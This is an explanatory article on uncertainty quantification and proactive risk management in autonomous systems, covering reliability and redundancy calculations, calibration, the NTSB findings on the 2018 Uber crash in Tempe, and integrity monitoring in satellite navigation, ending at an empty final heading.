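# Uncertainty quantification and proactive risk management in autonomous systems

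## Concepts from reliability engineering and machine learning

Uncertainty quantification means estimating numerically how wrong an output may be and how likely such an error is. Autonomous systems such as self-driving cars, pilotless aircraft and warehouse robots produce outputs many times a second, including their own position, the identity of the object ahead and where a cyclist will be in two seconds. Proactive risk management uses the uncertainty of those outputs to change the machine's behavior when the estimated chance or severity of harm rises, before any fault or harm occurs.

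For example, a self-driving delivery van might be travelling at 40 km/h along a residential street at dusk when its camera software gives a shape between two parked cars a 70% probability of being a rubbish bin and a 30% probability of being a child. No part of the van has failed, and "bin" is the better guess, but the van slows to 20 km/h. Ten metres further on, a clearer view shows a bin. Slowing down has delayed the van by a few seconds. If the software had passed only its best guess to the part that sets the speed, the van would have continued at 40 km/h. If the probabilities are accurate, it would have passed a child at that speed in three out of ten such situations.

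Fault tolerance, the older approach, keeps a system working after a component fails by detecting the fault and switching to a spare or a reduced mode. Both approaches usually rely on a runtime monitor, which watches the system as it operates, and a fallback, which is an action taken when normal operation looks too risky, such as braking, pulling over, turning back or asking a person for help. They differ in what triggers the fallback, and this difference dates back to how engineers first learned to calculate safety.

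### Reliability, redundancy and shared causes

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) distinguishes faults, errors and failures. A cracked solder joint in a wheel-speed sensor is a fault. When vibration opens the crack and the sensor reads zero, the brake computer holds a wrong internal value, which is an error. If the computer then commands the wrong brake pressure, its service is no longer correct, which is a failure. Laprie's *Dependability and Resilience of Computing Systems* presents these as a repeating chain, in which the brake computer's failure is in turn a fault inside the car.

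Reliability, written R(t), is the probability that a unit works without failure for a time t under stated conditions. The failure rate λ is the number of failures per unit of time among units still working. If λ stays constant, a fraction λ·dt of the survivors fails in each short interval dt, so dR/dt = −λR, and the solution is

R(t) = exp(−λt).

A sensor with λ = 0.00001 per hour has a reliability of exp(−0.01), or 0.99, over 1,000 hours. The formula implies that a unit with years of service is exactly as likely to survive the next hour as a new one. This fits electronics in mid-life fairly well, but not failures from early manufacturing defects or late wear.

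Some target failure rates are far too low for any test to confirm. *Dependability foundations*, a set of lecture slides, mentions a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ as a design target in avionics. If this means one failure in a billion hours, that is one failure in more than 100,000 years of operation. Engineers therefore calculate such rates from the failure rates of the parts, using a few standard tools. In failure modes and effects analysis, the analyst lists the ways each part can fail, traces each failure's effect on the whole system, and scores it for severity, likelihood and ease of detection. A fault tree starts with one unwanted event, such as an engine shutdown, and works down through AND and OR gates to the basic events that could produce it. Its minimal cut sets are the smallest combinations of basic events sufficient to cause the unwanted event.

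Redundancy, the provision of more units than the task needs, is the usual way to make a system more reliable than its parts. Suppose three units each have a reliability of 0.99, so that each fails with probability q = 0.01, and the system follows the majority. It fails only if at least two units fail:

3q²(1 − q) + q³ = 0.000297 + 0.000001 ≈ 0.0003.

Three ordinary units together are thus over thirty times less likely to fail than one, provided that they fail independently. Common-cause failure, in which one event disables several units at once, violates that assumption. *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, by Rausand and Lundteigen, describes the most widely used correction, the beta-factor model, which K. N. Fleming introduced in 1975. Beta is the fraction of a unit's failures that come from a shared cause, and the model assumes that such a cause disables every unit. With beta at 5%, the shared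 cause alone adds 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005, more than the entire figure above. The independent part drops slightly, to 0.00027, and the total comes to about 0.0008.

Adding more units barely helps. With five units and a majority of three, the independent part shrinks to about 0.00001, but the common-cause part stays at 0.0005. Rausand and Lundteigen point out that the common-cause term is the same however the units vote. In a fault tree, the common cause appears as a cut set with a single member.

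The value of beta is also uncertain. A checklist in IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, gives values between 1% and 10% for sensors, and Rausand and Lundteigen report criticism of its scores as somewhat arbitrary and unexplained. Across that range, the failure probability of the three-unit system rises from 0.0004 to 0.0012. Separation and diversity, meaning different designs, software, locations and maintenance crews, reduce beta.

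### From counting failures to predicting them

*The Evolving Paradigm of Reliability Engineering for Complex Systems* (2026), a review of the field's history, dates the discipline to the 1950s, when military electronics failed at unacceptable rates. Engineers then counted how often each type of component failed, without examining its internal workings. The American handbook MIL-HDBK-217F turned these counts into a formula that multiplies each part's base failure rate by factors for temperature, environment and quality, then adds up the results. The method did not explain why parts failed. It also assumed that parts fail independently and required data on many failures, which new or very reliable designs do not provide.

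In the 1980s, the physics-of-failure approach modelled the physical processes that cause components to fail. For example, a crack in a turbine disc grows with each load cycle according to Paris's law, da/dN = C(ΔK)^m, where a is the crack's length, N is the number of cycles, ΔK is the range of stress intensity at the crack's tip, and C and m are constants of the material. Engineers do not know the constants or the loads exactly, so they draw them from probability distributions and run the calculation many times to estimate a spread of lifetimes before building a prototype.

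That spread still describes a population under assumed loads. The third stage, prognostics, uses measurements from an individual machine to forecast how much useful life it has left. This stage made reliability engineering proactive in the sense used here, because a forecast permits repair before failure. Many of these forecasts now come from neural networks, which find patterns in past sensor records, and they hold only while future data resemble those records. According to the review, deep networks often make wrong predictions with high confidence when the data differ. For example, an electric aircraft may encounter a vibration pattern absent from the training set, and the software may classify it as safe.

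### Wrong with no part broken

A learned component can be wrong even when its hardware and code work as designed. The same review gives the example of phantom braking, in which a driver-assistance system brakes hard on a clear road because the scene contains a pattern outside its training data. It also cites the Boeing 737 MAX accidents, which are a less clear example because a false reading from one sensor triggered the flight software. However, the choice to rely on a single sensor was a design decision, which a failure rate does not describe.

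The tools described above all work less well for neural networks. Failure modes and effects analysis starts from the ways a part can break, but a network can mistake a child for a bin without anything having broken. A constant failure rate λ also makes little sense, because the error rate depends on the scenes the vehicle encounters, not on its hours of service. Redundancy is the least effective of these tools. Rausand and Lundteigen list "same software" among the factors that couple failures, and three copies of one network will make the same mistake on the same image. For such errors beta is close to 1, so a vote among three units with a reliability of 0.99 is no more reliable than a single unit. Networks of different designs do better only to the extent that their mistakes differ, which is doubtful when they were trained on the same data.

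The review concludes that the older methods are still needed but no longer enough, and that engineers should enforce limits on how such systems behave instead of relying on prediction alone. Engineers can also design the component to report a usable measure of its likely error with its output, which requires knowing where the error comes from.

### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

*Uncertainty in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Khan, Beena and colleagues, 2026) surveys 186 studies of machines that couple software to physical processes. It starts from the distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, which has a long history in probability. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the world or the sensors, such as a gust that catches a drone or noise in a range finder. Statistics can describe it, but more training data does not remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack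 of knowledge, such as an approximate value for tyre friction or a kind of junction missing from the training set, and more data could reduce it. The same thing can cause both kinds, as weather does when it varies randomly and the vehicle has not been tested in it.

The distinction matters because noise calls for margin, such as a longer following distance, while ignorance may call for leaving the situation or asking someone. But the phrase "more data could reduce it" can mislead, as *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) shows with a small construction. Inputs come from two regions. In region 0 every label is a fair coin flip, and in region 1 every label equals one hidden bit, J. All the training data come from region 0, and the system must predict a label in region 1.

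The standard decomposition of uncertainty about an answer Y, given data D, is

H(Y | D) = H(Y | J, D) + I(J; Y | D).

The left side is the total uncertainty, measured as entropy. The first term on the right is the aleatoric part, which is the uncertainty that would remain if J were known. The second is the epistemic part, which is the information that J carries about the answer. In Young's construction, the aleatoric term is zero and the epistemic term is one bit. A single sample from region 1 reduces the epistemic term to zero, while a million more samples from region 0 leave it unchanged.

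A vehicle may learn nothing about ice from more driving on dry asphalt. Adding some data from icy roads helps, but Young shows that if a fraction η of the samples comes from the unfamiliar region, the number of samples needed grows as 1/η. A fleet that meets ice on one trip in 100,000 therefore needs something like 100,000 trips before it can learn much about ice.

Young's second result concerns how engineers measure epistemic uncertainty. They usually train several networks separately, as an ensemble, and take disagreement among them as a sign of ignorance. Young proved that under one kind of training this disagreement shrinks to zero while the true epistemic uncertainty stays the same. In experiments, the disagreement fell by three orders of magnitude while the true uncertainty stayed flat. When the networks instead fit a fixed dataset exactly, their disagreement reflects the random values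 from which training began. These proofs cover idealised training regimes and do not show that every ensemble is useless, but they mean that agreement among networks is weak evidence that a situation is familiar.

Others doubt the two-way division itself. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) argues that researchers use the two terms for more concepts than two terms can distinguish. *Position* (2026), a paper for that year's International Conference on Machine Learning, adds a third source, domain uncertainty. Predicting the label y from the input x does not account for how unusual x is, so the paper proposes that systems model the joint distribution of x and y, which also covers how likely such an input is. This matters for vehicles because the other estimates are least trustworthy when the input is unfamiliar.

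### Calibration, distribution shift and the path to a decision

A stated uncertainty is useful only if the number has a clear meaning. *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981) defines probability using a blindfolded draw from a basket of coupons numbered 1 to 1,000. A probability of 0.632 is the confidence one has in drawing number 632 or lower, and the same figure can then describe confidence about a one-off event such as a horse race. A neural network's confidence score is also a number between 0 and 1, but only comparison with outcomes can show whether it behaves like a probability. If it does, the network is well calibrated, which means, for example, that about 90% of the outputs given 90% confidence are correct.

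Calibration is an average over a test set, so a model that is calibrated overall can still be overconfident in some conditions. For example, a pedestrian detector might report 90% confidence in 1,000 test scenes, 900 by day and 100 by night. If it is right in 855 of the day scenes (95%) and 45 of the night scenes (45%), it is right in 900 of the 1,000 and therefore perfectly calibrated on the test set. If the vehicle is then used only at night, the detector still reports 90% confidence but is wrong more often than right.

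A distribution shift is a difference between the conditions of training or calibration and those of use. Changing seasons, ageing sensors or a move to a new city can cause one. Developers guard against such shifts in part by specifying an operational design domain, the roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which a system is approved to operate. But someone has to set the boundaries of that domain, and the vehicle has to detect when it has crossed them.

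Errors also grow as they pass through the system. Khan and colleagues describe how uncertainty in the estimate of the present state passes into predictions, then into decisions and finally into movement. Suppose a perception system locates a pedestrian to within 0.2 metres and measures walking speed to within 0.3 metres per second, both as standard deviations. Three seconds ahead, the speed error alone contributes 0.9 metres of uncertainty in position, and the two errors together, if independent, contribute about 0.92. An error that large can put the predicted position on the kerb when the pedestrian will be in the lane, and the calculation does not allow for the pedestrian changing direction. If any stage passes on only a single best estimate, the next stage treats that estimate as exact.

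### Risk and the threshold for acting

A probability alone is not enough to decide what to do. Kaplan and Garrick defined risk by three questions: what can happen, how likely is it, and what are the consequences? The answers form a set of triplets (sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ), each giving a scenario, its probability and its damage, and they added a residual scenario for everything the analyst had not thought of. Work from the Hoover Institution in 2025 still describes risk this way. Their definition also makes risk depend on knowledge. A hole in the road around the corner is less of a risk to a driver who knows about it. Awareness therefore counts as a safeguard, which is the basic argument for uncertainty quantification.

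The severity of a failure depends on the situation in which it occurs. *Risk Structures* (Gleirscher, 2019) gives the example of an airbag that inflates without a crash, which jolts the driver and also distracts them if they are driving manually rather than in autonomous mode. No table drawn up at design time covers every combination of failure and situation, so Gleirscher builds models of risk into the machine to let it assess risk while running.

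The simplest rule for acting on such an assessment follows from comparing costs. Let p be the probability of harm if the vehicle carries on, H the cost of that harm, and C the cost of a precaution that would prevent it. The precaution costs C whether or not the danger was real. Carrying on costs pH on average. The precaution is the cheaper choice when C < pH, that is, when

p > C/H.

If the precaution prevents only a fraction e of the harm, the threshold becomes C/(eH).

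To see the effect of overconfidence, suppose a collision is 100 times as bad as a needless hard stop, so that the threshold for braking hard is a 1% probability of collision. A car travels at 15 metres per second (54 km/h) towards a parked van that may hide a pedestrian. As more of the scene comes into view, the correct probability of a collision doubles every half second, but the car's software reports a quarter of the correct value.

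| Time | Distance to the van | Correct probability | Reported probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 s | 45 m | 0.25% | 0.06% |
| 0.5 s | 37.5 m | 0.5% | 0.13% |
| 1.0 s | 30 m | 1% | 0.25% |
| 1.5 s | 22.5 m | 2% | 0.5% |
| 2.0 s | 15 m | 4% | 1% |

A car with correct estimates reaches the threshold at 30 metres. Braking at 6 metres per second squared, it needs about 19 metres to stop and has 11 to spare. The overconfident car, with the same rule and brakes, reaches the threshold a second later, with 15 metres left, and would hit a pedestrian at about 24 km/h. Software that erred in the other direction, reporting four times the correct value, would brake at 45 metres, where the correct value would not justify stopping under the rule, and would do so again at every parked van.

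A collision is far worse than a hundred needless stops, so real thresholds for stopping are below a 1% chance of collision, and low probabilities are the hardest to check. An engineer needs about a million recorded cases that a system rated at one in 100,000 to expect even ten events. A system that is well calibrated at 90% confidence may still be poorly calibrated at such low probabilities.

Kaplan and Garrick would also have objected to the threshold rule because it multiplies probability by consequence. They thought it misleading to define risk as this product, which equates a rare catastrophe with a frequent scrape. Designers can meet the objection by capping the probability of the worst outcomes separately. In *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) formulate the planning problem as minimising cost while keeping the vehicle safe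 with a probability of at least 1 − ε, where ε is the risk its designers will tolerate.

### Reactive and proactive safety

Zheng and colleagues reviewed how vehicles plan for kinds of events that designers can foresee without knowing when they will happen, such as a sensor outage or another car cutting in. They divide the methods into reactive safety, which acts after the vehicle has observed the event or reliably inferred it, and proactive safety, which plans while several possibilities remain open. If a car in the next lane may cut in, a reactive planner drives on until it detects the manoeuvre and then brakes. A proactive planner computes both futures as branches of a tree and chooses a shared first stretch that keeps either one safe, perhaps by slowing slightly. It commits to one branch only after it observes whether the other car is cutting in.

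This is narrower than proactive risk management in general, since a vehicle can slow down in fog without planning any branches. But it addresses a weakness of purely reactive systems, which may detect a problem only after the vehicle has entered a state from which no control input can avoid a failure. Detection nearly came too late in this way for the overconfident car above. However, the tree used in proactive planning grows quickly in dense traffic, and the pruning that keeps it computable may remove a branch that matters. Reactive methods run fast because they do most of their heavy calculation in advance. According to the review, future vehicles will therefore probably use both, with a reactive filter beneath a proactive planner.

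Zheng and colleagues suggest, as an illustration, that a planner might treat another vehicle's cut-in as settled once its estimated probability passes 0.95. They note that everything after that depends on whether the estimate is well calibrated. They also find that methods for physical hazards often come with formal guarantees, which assume that perception errors are bounded, while methods for unfamiliar objects and scenes are supported mostly by trials.

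Zheng and colleagues found in their survey of the literature that researchers increasingly handle other road users proactively, but handle internal faults, such as a dead sensor or a burst tyre, mostly by reacting. Their explanation is that such faults are abrupt and binary, so once a part has failed, the urgent task is to stabilise the vehicle or stop it safely, and there is little to deliberate about. This is sound for a burst tyre but less so for a lens that fogs over ten minutes or a battery that weakens over a flight, where a forecast could come well before the failure.

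## The 2018 Tempe crash

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car operated by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car hit her at 39 mph (63 km/h). Its sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds earlier, but it had not slowed down for her. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed those seconds from the car's logs in its final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The logs showed no sensor or system failure, so a safety system that reacts only to faults would not have been triggered.

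The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber had fitted with radar, cameras and lidar, which measures distances with laser light. It drove itself only on routes that Uber had mapped in advance. An employee in the driver's seat, the vehicle operator, had to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The road had street lighting but no crosswalk at the crash site.

### The last 5.6 seconds

Uber's software gave each detected object one of four labels: vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle or "other" (unknown). It used the label to assign the object an assumed goal. It usually assumed that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would continue along that lane. It assigned no goal to an "other", so it treated the object as stationary and disregarded it unless it was directly in the car's path. It also assigned no goal to a pedestrian away from a crosswalk. It could still predict a crossing from the person's measured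 speed if the label "pedestrian" persisted, but it never gave Herzberg that label.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Label | Predicted path and response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle (radar) | None; not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other (lidar) | Standing still; not in the car's path |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle (lidar) | Standing still; not in the car's path |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Moving along the lane to the car's left |
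| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between standing still and moving along the left lane |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Standing still; not in the car's path |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Moving along the left lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's path; car plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path; emergency recognised, braking suppressed |
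| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path; alert sounds, gradual slowdown planned |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | – | Operator takes the steering wheel |

The car slowed slightly before the emergency because it was approaching a planned right turn, not because of Herzberg. The operator braked 0.7 seconds after the impact. Some early accounts differ from these details. Fortune (2018), drawing on the NTSB's preliminary findings, reported that the software first labelled Herzberg an "unknown object" and recognised the need for emergency braking 1.3 seconds before impact.

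### How a new label erased the tracked history

The software normally predicted an object's path from its goal and its tracked history, the positions where the sensors had already detected it. When an object's label changed, the software stopped using the earlier positions. A single position gives no direction of travel, so the software usually treated Herzberg as stationary after each new label. If the label lasted until the next reading, the software assigned her a goal and predicted that she would travel along the left lane, but neither prediction placed her in front of the car.

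The NTSB's measurements allow a rough estimate of how much earlier the software could have predicted Herzberg's path using the positions it discarded. She was about 3 metres from the kerb of the central median at 5.6 seconds before impact. At 3.9 seconds she had just entered the left through lane, which began about 6 metres from that kerb, so she was crossing at roughly 1.8 metres per second. The lane was 4.1 metres wide, so at a steady pace she would enter the car's lane about 2.3 seconds later, or 1.6 seconds before impact. The software first placed her partly in the car's path at 1.5 seconds. By extending a straight line through her earlier positions, it could have predicted at 3.9 seconds that she would enter that path, when the car was still 74 metres away.

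The software could generate several possible paths for an object, but it based them on the current label. The design that NTSB described had no mechanism for slowing the car when the label kept changing. These changes were a sign of perception uncertainty that engineers could have used without any formal method for measuring it. *Fast or Accurate?* (2022), a law article, argues that the car had no adequate way of handling uncertain sensor data, and that slowing down to resolve the uncertainty would probably have been safe because there was no other traffic. The article also says the sensors finally agreed that a pedestrian was present, but the last label in the logs was "bicycle".

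Hekmatnejad, Hoxha and colleagues (2022), in *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles*, wrote a rule against this fault that a program can check. An object must receive a label within one second of detection and keep that label until the object disappears. Counting from the radar's first detection, the Tempe software broke this rule 4.2 seconds before the impact. Their program checks recordings, so it could have exposed the fault during development but could not have stopped the car. The rule is also strict, and a car that slowed whenever a label changed would probably slow far too often. In a six-image sequence from KITTI, a public driving dataset, a standard detector relabelled a cyclist as a pedestrian within a fifth of a second. Hekmatnejad and colleagues suggest a looser version that requires the right label in four frames out of five.

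*Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024) describes a later crash that also involved unstable labels. In October 2023, a Cruise robotaxi struck a pedestrian in San Francisco after another car had hit the same person. The robotaxi lost continuous tracking of the pedestrian two seconds before its own impact, and after that it labeled them correctly only intermittently.

### One second without braking

Uber's engineers defined an emergency as a situation in which avoiding a collision required deceleration above 7 m/s² or jerk, the rate at which deceleration changes, above 5 m/s³. When the software detected an emergency, it withheld braking for one second, which Uber called action suppression. During that second, the software checked the hazard and looked for another path, and the operator could take over. The system did not alert the operator when the second began.

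Uber's reason was false alarms, according to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a technical report from the same investigation. The unfinished software sometimes detected hazards that did not exist, and the engineers did not want it to respond with extreme manoeuvres. The concern was reasonable, since braking hard for no reason can itself cause a crash. Between September 2016 and March 2018, Uber recorded 37 other crashes and incidents with its test cars in autonomous mode. In 25 of them, another vehicle rear-ended the test car, though NTSB did not attribute these to needless braking.

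If the danger remained after one second, the software braked up to its limits only if this would still prevent the collision. Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually, without braking hard to soften the impact. A stationary obstacle in the lane would always lead to the alert and gradual slowing, because suppression began when the car could no longer stop within its limits, and at 44 mph it would be about 20 metres closer a second later. Hard braking could follow only if the danger had eased in the meantime. The NTSB accepted that a brief suppression may be reasonable in developmental software, but found that not braking when a crash was unavoidable increased the risk of testing on public roads.

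Early press reports placed the false-alarm problem in the tuning of Uber's perception software. The 4brad blog post *Uber reported to have made an error tuning perception system* quotes a leaked claim that Uber had tuned the software to react less to harmless objects, such as floating plastic bags, and had gone too far. Another 4brad post, *Early leaks and reports on Uber weren't too long on the truth*, disputes such accounts. The NTSB found that the concern about false alarms affected the crash through the suppression of braking.

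Volvo had also equipped the car with automatic emergency braking, which could have served as a backup of a different design. Uber disabled this system whenever the self-driving software was active, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brake module could not rank competing commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movement. Its system avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three, although the simulation assumed ideal sensors.

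### What slowing earlier would have changed

At 44 mph, or 19.7 metres per second, a car braking at 7 m/s² stops in

19.7² / (2 × 7) ≈ 28 metres.

At that speed the car travels about 24 metres in 1.2 seconds, so when the software recognised the emergency, it could no longer stop the car in time without exceeding its own braking limit. The jerk limit made this worse, because the brakes would have needed 1.4 seconds to reach the full allowed force. The table compares four cases and assumes no delay in computation or in applying the brakes.

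| Case | Distance needed | Distance left | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 m/s² immediately, at 1.2 s | 28 m | 24 m | Impact at about 17 mph |
| 7 m/s² with the jerk limit, at 1.2 s | 41 m | 24 m | Impact at about 35 mph |
| 9 m/s² immediately, at 1.2 s | 21 m | 24 m | Stops just short |
| Gentle slowing from 3.9 s, then 7 m/s² with the jerk limit at 1.2 s | 20 m | 27 m | Stops about 7 m short |

The third case uses the deceleration that police measured as possible for this car on this road. In the first three cases, the speed is a constant 44 mph until braking begins. Using the logged speeds, which include the slowing for the turn, leaves about 22 metres instead of 24 but does not change the outcomes.

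In the last case, we assume that the software had treated changing labels as a reason for caution, but that Herzberg had kept walking as she did and the software had still recognised the danger only 1.2 seconds before the impact. By 3.9 seconds before the impact, the label had changed from vehicle to other and back again. If the car had then begun to slow at 2 m/s², which is comfortable for passengers, it would have been travelling at 33 mph with 27 metres left when the software recognised the danger. It could have stopped within both of Uber's limits, so the situation would not have counted as an emergency and suppression would not have begun.

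Even without harder braking, the car would have reached the crossing point about a second later than it did. By then, Herzberg would have been about 1.8 metres further on, perhaps out of the car's path.

The result depends on how hard the car brakes. At 1 m/s², it would have needed about 30 metres at the moment of recognition but had only 24. Suppression would have applied, and the car would have arrived at about 36 mph, only 0.2 seconds later than it did.

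The gentler slowdown, from 45 to 33 mph at 2 m/s² and back up at the same rate, delays the car by less than a second, so under the threshold rule p > C/H even a small probability of a collision would justify it. It is not known how often the labels flickered on ordinary trips, and therefore how often such a rule would have slowed the car unnecessarily.

### The operator and the company

The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system, not the software, as the probable cause of the crash. It attributed this failure to her being distracted throughout the trip by her phone, which was streaming a television show. She spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put the phone, and she was looking down from six seconds until about one second before the impact. The NTSB calculated that an attentive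 operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and begin to brake.

NTSB listed three contributing failures at Uber: inadequate assessment of safety risks, ineffective oversight of operators, and a lack of measures against automation complacency, the tendency to stop watching a machine that usually works. It traced all three to an inadequate safety culture. Uber's self-driving group had no safety division and rarely reviewed recordings from the cameras facing its operators. About five months before the crash, it had cut the crew of each car from two people to one. NTSB also found that Herzberg contributed to the crash by crossing away from a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, as did Arizona's transportation department through insufficient oversight. *Criminal Liability in AI-Enabled Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) wrongly gives the safety culture as NTSB's most likely cause.

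Uber's emergency procedure thus relied on an operator whose attention the company seldom checked. The NTSB cited research showing that people are worse at detecting an automated system's failures when it rarely fails, and this operator had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode. The software and the operator were therefore not independent safeguards, because long stretches of good driving by the software made the operator less likely to notice a failure. In *Learning from the failure of autonomous and intelligent systems*, Macrae (2021) used the investigation to identify five kinds of risk: structural, organisational, technological, epistemic and cultural.

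Uber knew before the crash that people crossed this route away from crosswalks. Its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and operators told investigators that they routinely met such pedestrians. Uber trained operators for these encounters with motorised dummies, but its software could not anticipate them. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey, nevertheless cites Tempe among the crashes that justify detecting unfamiliar inputs and responding with a conservative fallback.

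### Uber's changes and the simulated re-run

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash and resumed in December 2018. By then the software kept an object's tracked history when its label changed, and it could assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber had removed action suppression and allowed hard braking even when braking could only soften an impact. It had also raised the jerk limit from 5 to 20 m/s³, which by the arithmetic above cuts the stopping distance at 44 mph from about 41 metres to 31. Volvo's emergency braking now stayed on during autonomous driving. Each car again carried two people, and a camera system chimed when the person in the driver's seat looked away for several seconds. Uber also set up a separate safety department.

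At NTSB's request, Uber ran the sensor data from the crash through a September 2018 version of the software. According to Uber, the new version labelled Herzberg a pedestrian at 88 metres, 4.5 seconds before the original impact, predicted her crossing, and began braking more than 4 seconds before the impact, which would have prevented the crash. The result is encouraging, but Uber conducted the test itself, on the crash that had prompted many of the changes, and the new version also contained other changes. Because the new version labelled Herzberg correctly, the test does not show what the car would have done if the label had kept changing. None of the changes that NTSB described made the car slow down when the software was unsure how to label an object.

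Uber reported no increase in false alarms after it removed action suppression, but at the time it was testing only on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph. The lower speed was itself a substantial precaution that required no estimate of uncertainty. At 25 mph, a car that recognises a hazard 1.2 seconds ahead is about 13 metres away from it and needs about 11 metres to stop under the new jerk limit.

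## Satellite navigation that reports when its position cannot be trusted

Aircraft satellite receivers have long been able to estimate how wrong their own output may be and withdraw it when the estimate is too large, which Uber's test car could not do. Aviation has known this technique, called receiver autonomous integrity monitoring (RAIM), since the late 1980s and has relied on it for horizontal navigation since 1993, according to the EU-U.S. Working Group C ARAIM Technical Subgroup's *Milestone 2 Report* (2015). The report describes an advanced version, ARAIM, which combines several satellite constellations, such as the American GPS and the European Galileo, and is meant to guide aircraft vertically as well.

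### The terms of the guarantee

The alert limit is the largest position error that an operation can tolerate. A receiver cannot measure its actual error without its true position, so it calculates a protection level, a distance that the error should exceed only with a very small stated probability. As the European Space Agency explains in its navigation reference pages, the system becomes unavailable when the protection level exceeds the alert limit, whatever the actual error is.

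The time-to-alert is the longest permitted delay between the error passing the alert limit and an effective warning. *Integrity and Credibility in Navigation* (Yan, Song and colleagues, 2026) defines hazardous misleading information as an event in which the system declares the position available, the error is beyond the alert limit, and no effective warning arrives within the time-to-alert. Integrity risk is the probability of that event during the operation.

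One such operation is LPV-200, an approach in which satellite guidance takes an aircraft down to 200 feet (61 metres) above the runway, where the pilot decides whether to land or go around. The alert limit is 35 metres vertically and 40 metres horizontally, and the time-to-alert is six seconds. *Localization Requirements for Autonomous Vehicles* (Reid, Houts and colleagues, 2019) gives the allowed risk as 10⁻⁷ per approach, which lasts about 150 seconds. The possible outcomes with the 35-metre vertical limit are as follows.

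| Actual error | Protection level | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 5 m | 20 m | Position is usable |
| 5 m | 40 m | Receiver withdraws a good position |
| 40 m | 45 m | Receiver withdraws a bad position |
| 25 m | 20 m | The bound has failed, but the error is tolerable |
| 40 m | 20 m | Hazardous misleading information, unless a warning arrives within six seconds |

### Comparing solutions that leave signals out

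A receiver times the arrival of each satellite's signal and converts the delay into a distance. Its clock is slightly wrong, so it must solve for four unknowns: three coordinates and the clock error. Four satellites are enough but leave no extra measurement to check the answer against. A fifth can reveal an inconsistency. A receiver needs at least six to detect and exclude a single bad signal, as Lee, Seo and Kassas (2022) note in *Urban Road Safety Prediction*.

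The ARAIM procedure runs in this order:

1. The receiver sets up a model of the normal error of each signal, using values that a ground system supplies.
2. It computes a position from all the signals in view.
3. It lists the faults it must guard against, given how often satellites and constellations fail.
4. For each fault on the list, it computes a second position without the suspect signals.
5. It compares each of these positions with the first. The distance between them is the solution separation, and each has a threshold.
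6. If any separation exceeds its threshold, the receiver tries excluding signals until the rest agree.
7. It calculates the protection levels for the signals that remain.
8. It compares these, and some accuracy figures, with the limits for the operation. If all are within limits, the position is available.

A one-dimensional case shows how steps 4 to 6 work. Suppose six satellites give separate estimates of an aircraft's height: 98, 99, 100, 101, 102 and 130 metres. The average is 105. Leaving out the sixth signal changes the average to 100, a separation of 5 metres, while leaving out any other signal changes it by at most 1.4 metres. If the threshold is 2 metres, only the sixth satellite fails the test. The receiver excludes it and repeats the comparison with the other five, where no separation exceeds 0.5 metres.

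The list of faults grows quickly as satellites become less reliable. With 20 satellites in view and a fault probability of 10⁻⁵ for each, the receiver has to check 20 subsets. At 10⁻⁴ it has to check 180, and at 10⁻³ possibly more than a thousand.

The comparison also depends on most of the signals being right. In April 2014, most of the satellites in GLONASS, the Russian constellation, were faulty at once. This was a common-cause failure, and adding more GLONASS satellites would not have helped. ARAIM therefore includes the failure of a whole constellation in its list of faults, with a probability of up to 10⁻⁴, and computes a position without any of that constellation's satellites. This works only if the other constellation can fix the position well by itself.

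### Calculating the protection level

If no signal is faulty and the position error follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the protection level is a fixed multiple of σ. For an allowed risk of 10⁻⁷ the multiple is 5.33. With σ = 1.5 metres, the protection level is

5.33 × 1.5 ≈ 8 metres.

This leaves out faults too small for the receiver to detect. A fault that moves the position by slightly less than the threshold passes the test, so the protection level must cover it too. If we ignore small constant biases, the receiver looks for the value PL that satisfies

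2Q(PL/σ₀) + Σ pₖ Q((PL − Tₖ)/σₖ) = allowed risk.

Q(x) is the probability that a normally distributed error exceeds its mean by more than x standard deviations. The first term is the risk without a fault, where σ₀ is the standard deviation of the position computed from all signals. The second term sums the risk from each fault k, where pₖ is the fault's probability, Tₖ is its threshold and σₖ is the standard deviation of the position computed without the suspect signals. Some versions, including *Jackknife ARAIM* (2025), simplify the calculation by giving every fault an equal share of the allowed risk.

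Suppose only one fault needs considering, with a probability of 10⁻⁵, and the position without the suspect satellite has a standard deviation of 2 metres. The separation between the two positions then has a standard deviation of √(2² − 1.5²), or 1.3 metres. A threshold of five times that, 6.6 metres, keeps false alarms rare. The protection level is then 11.3 metres, and almost all the remaining risk comes from the undetected fault.

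### Why the tails matter

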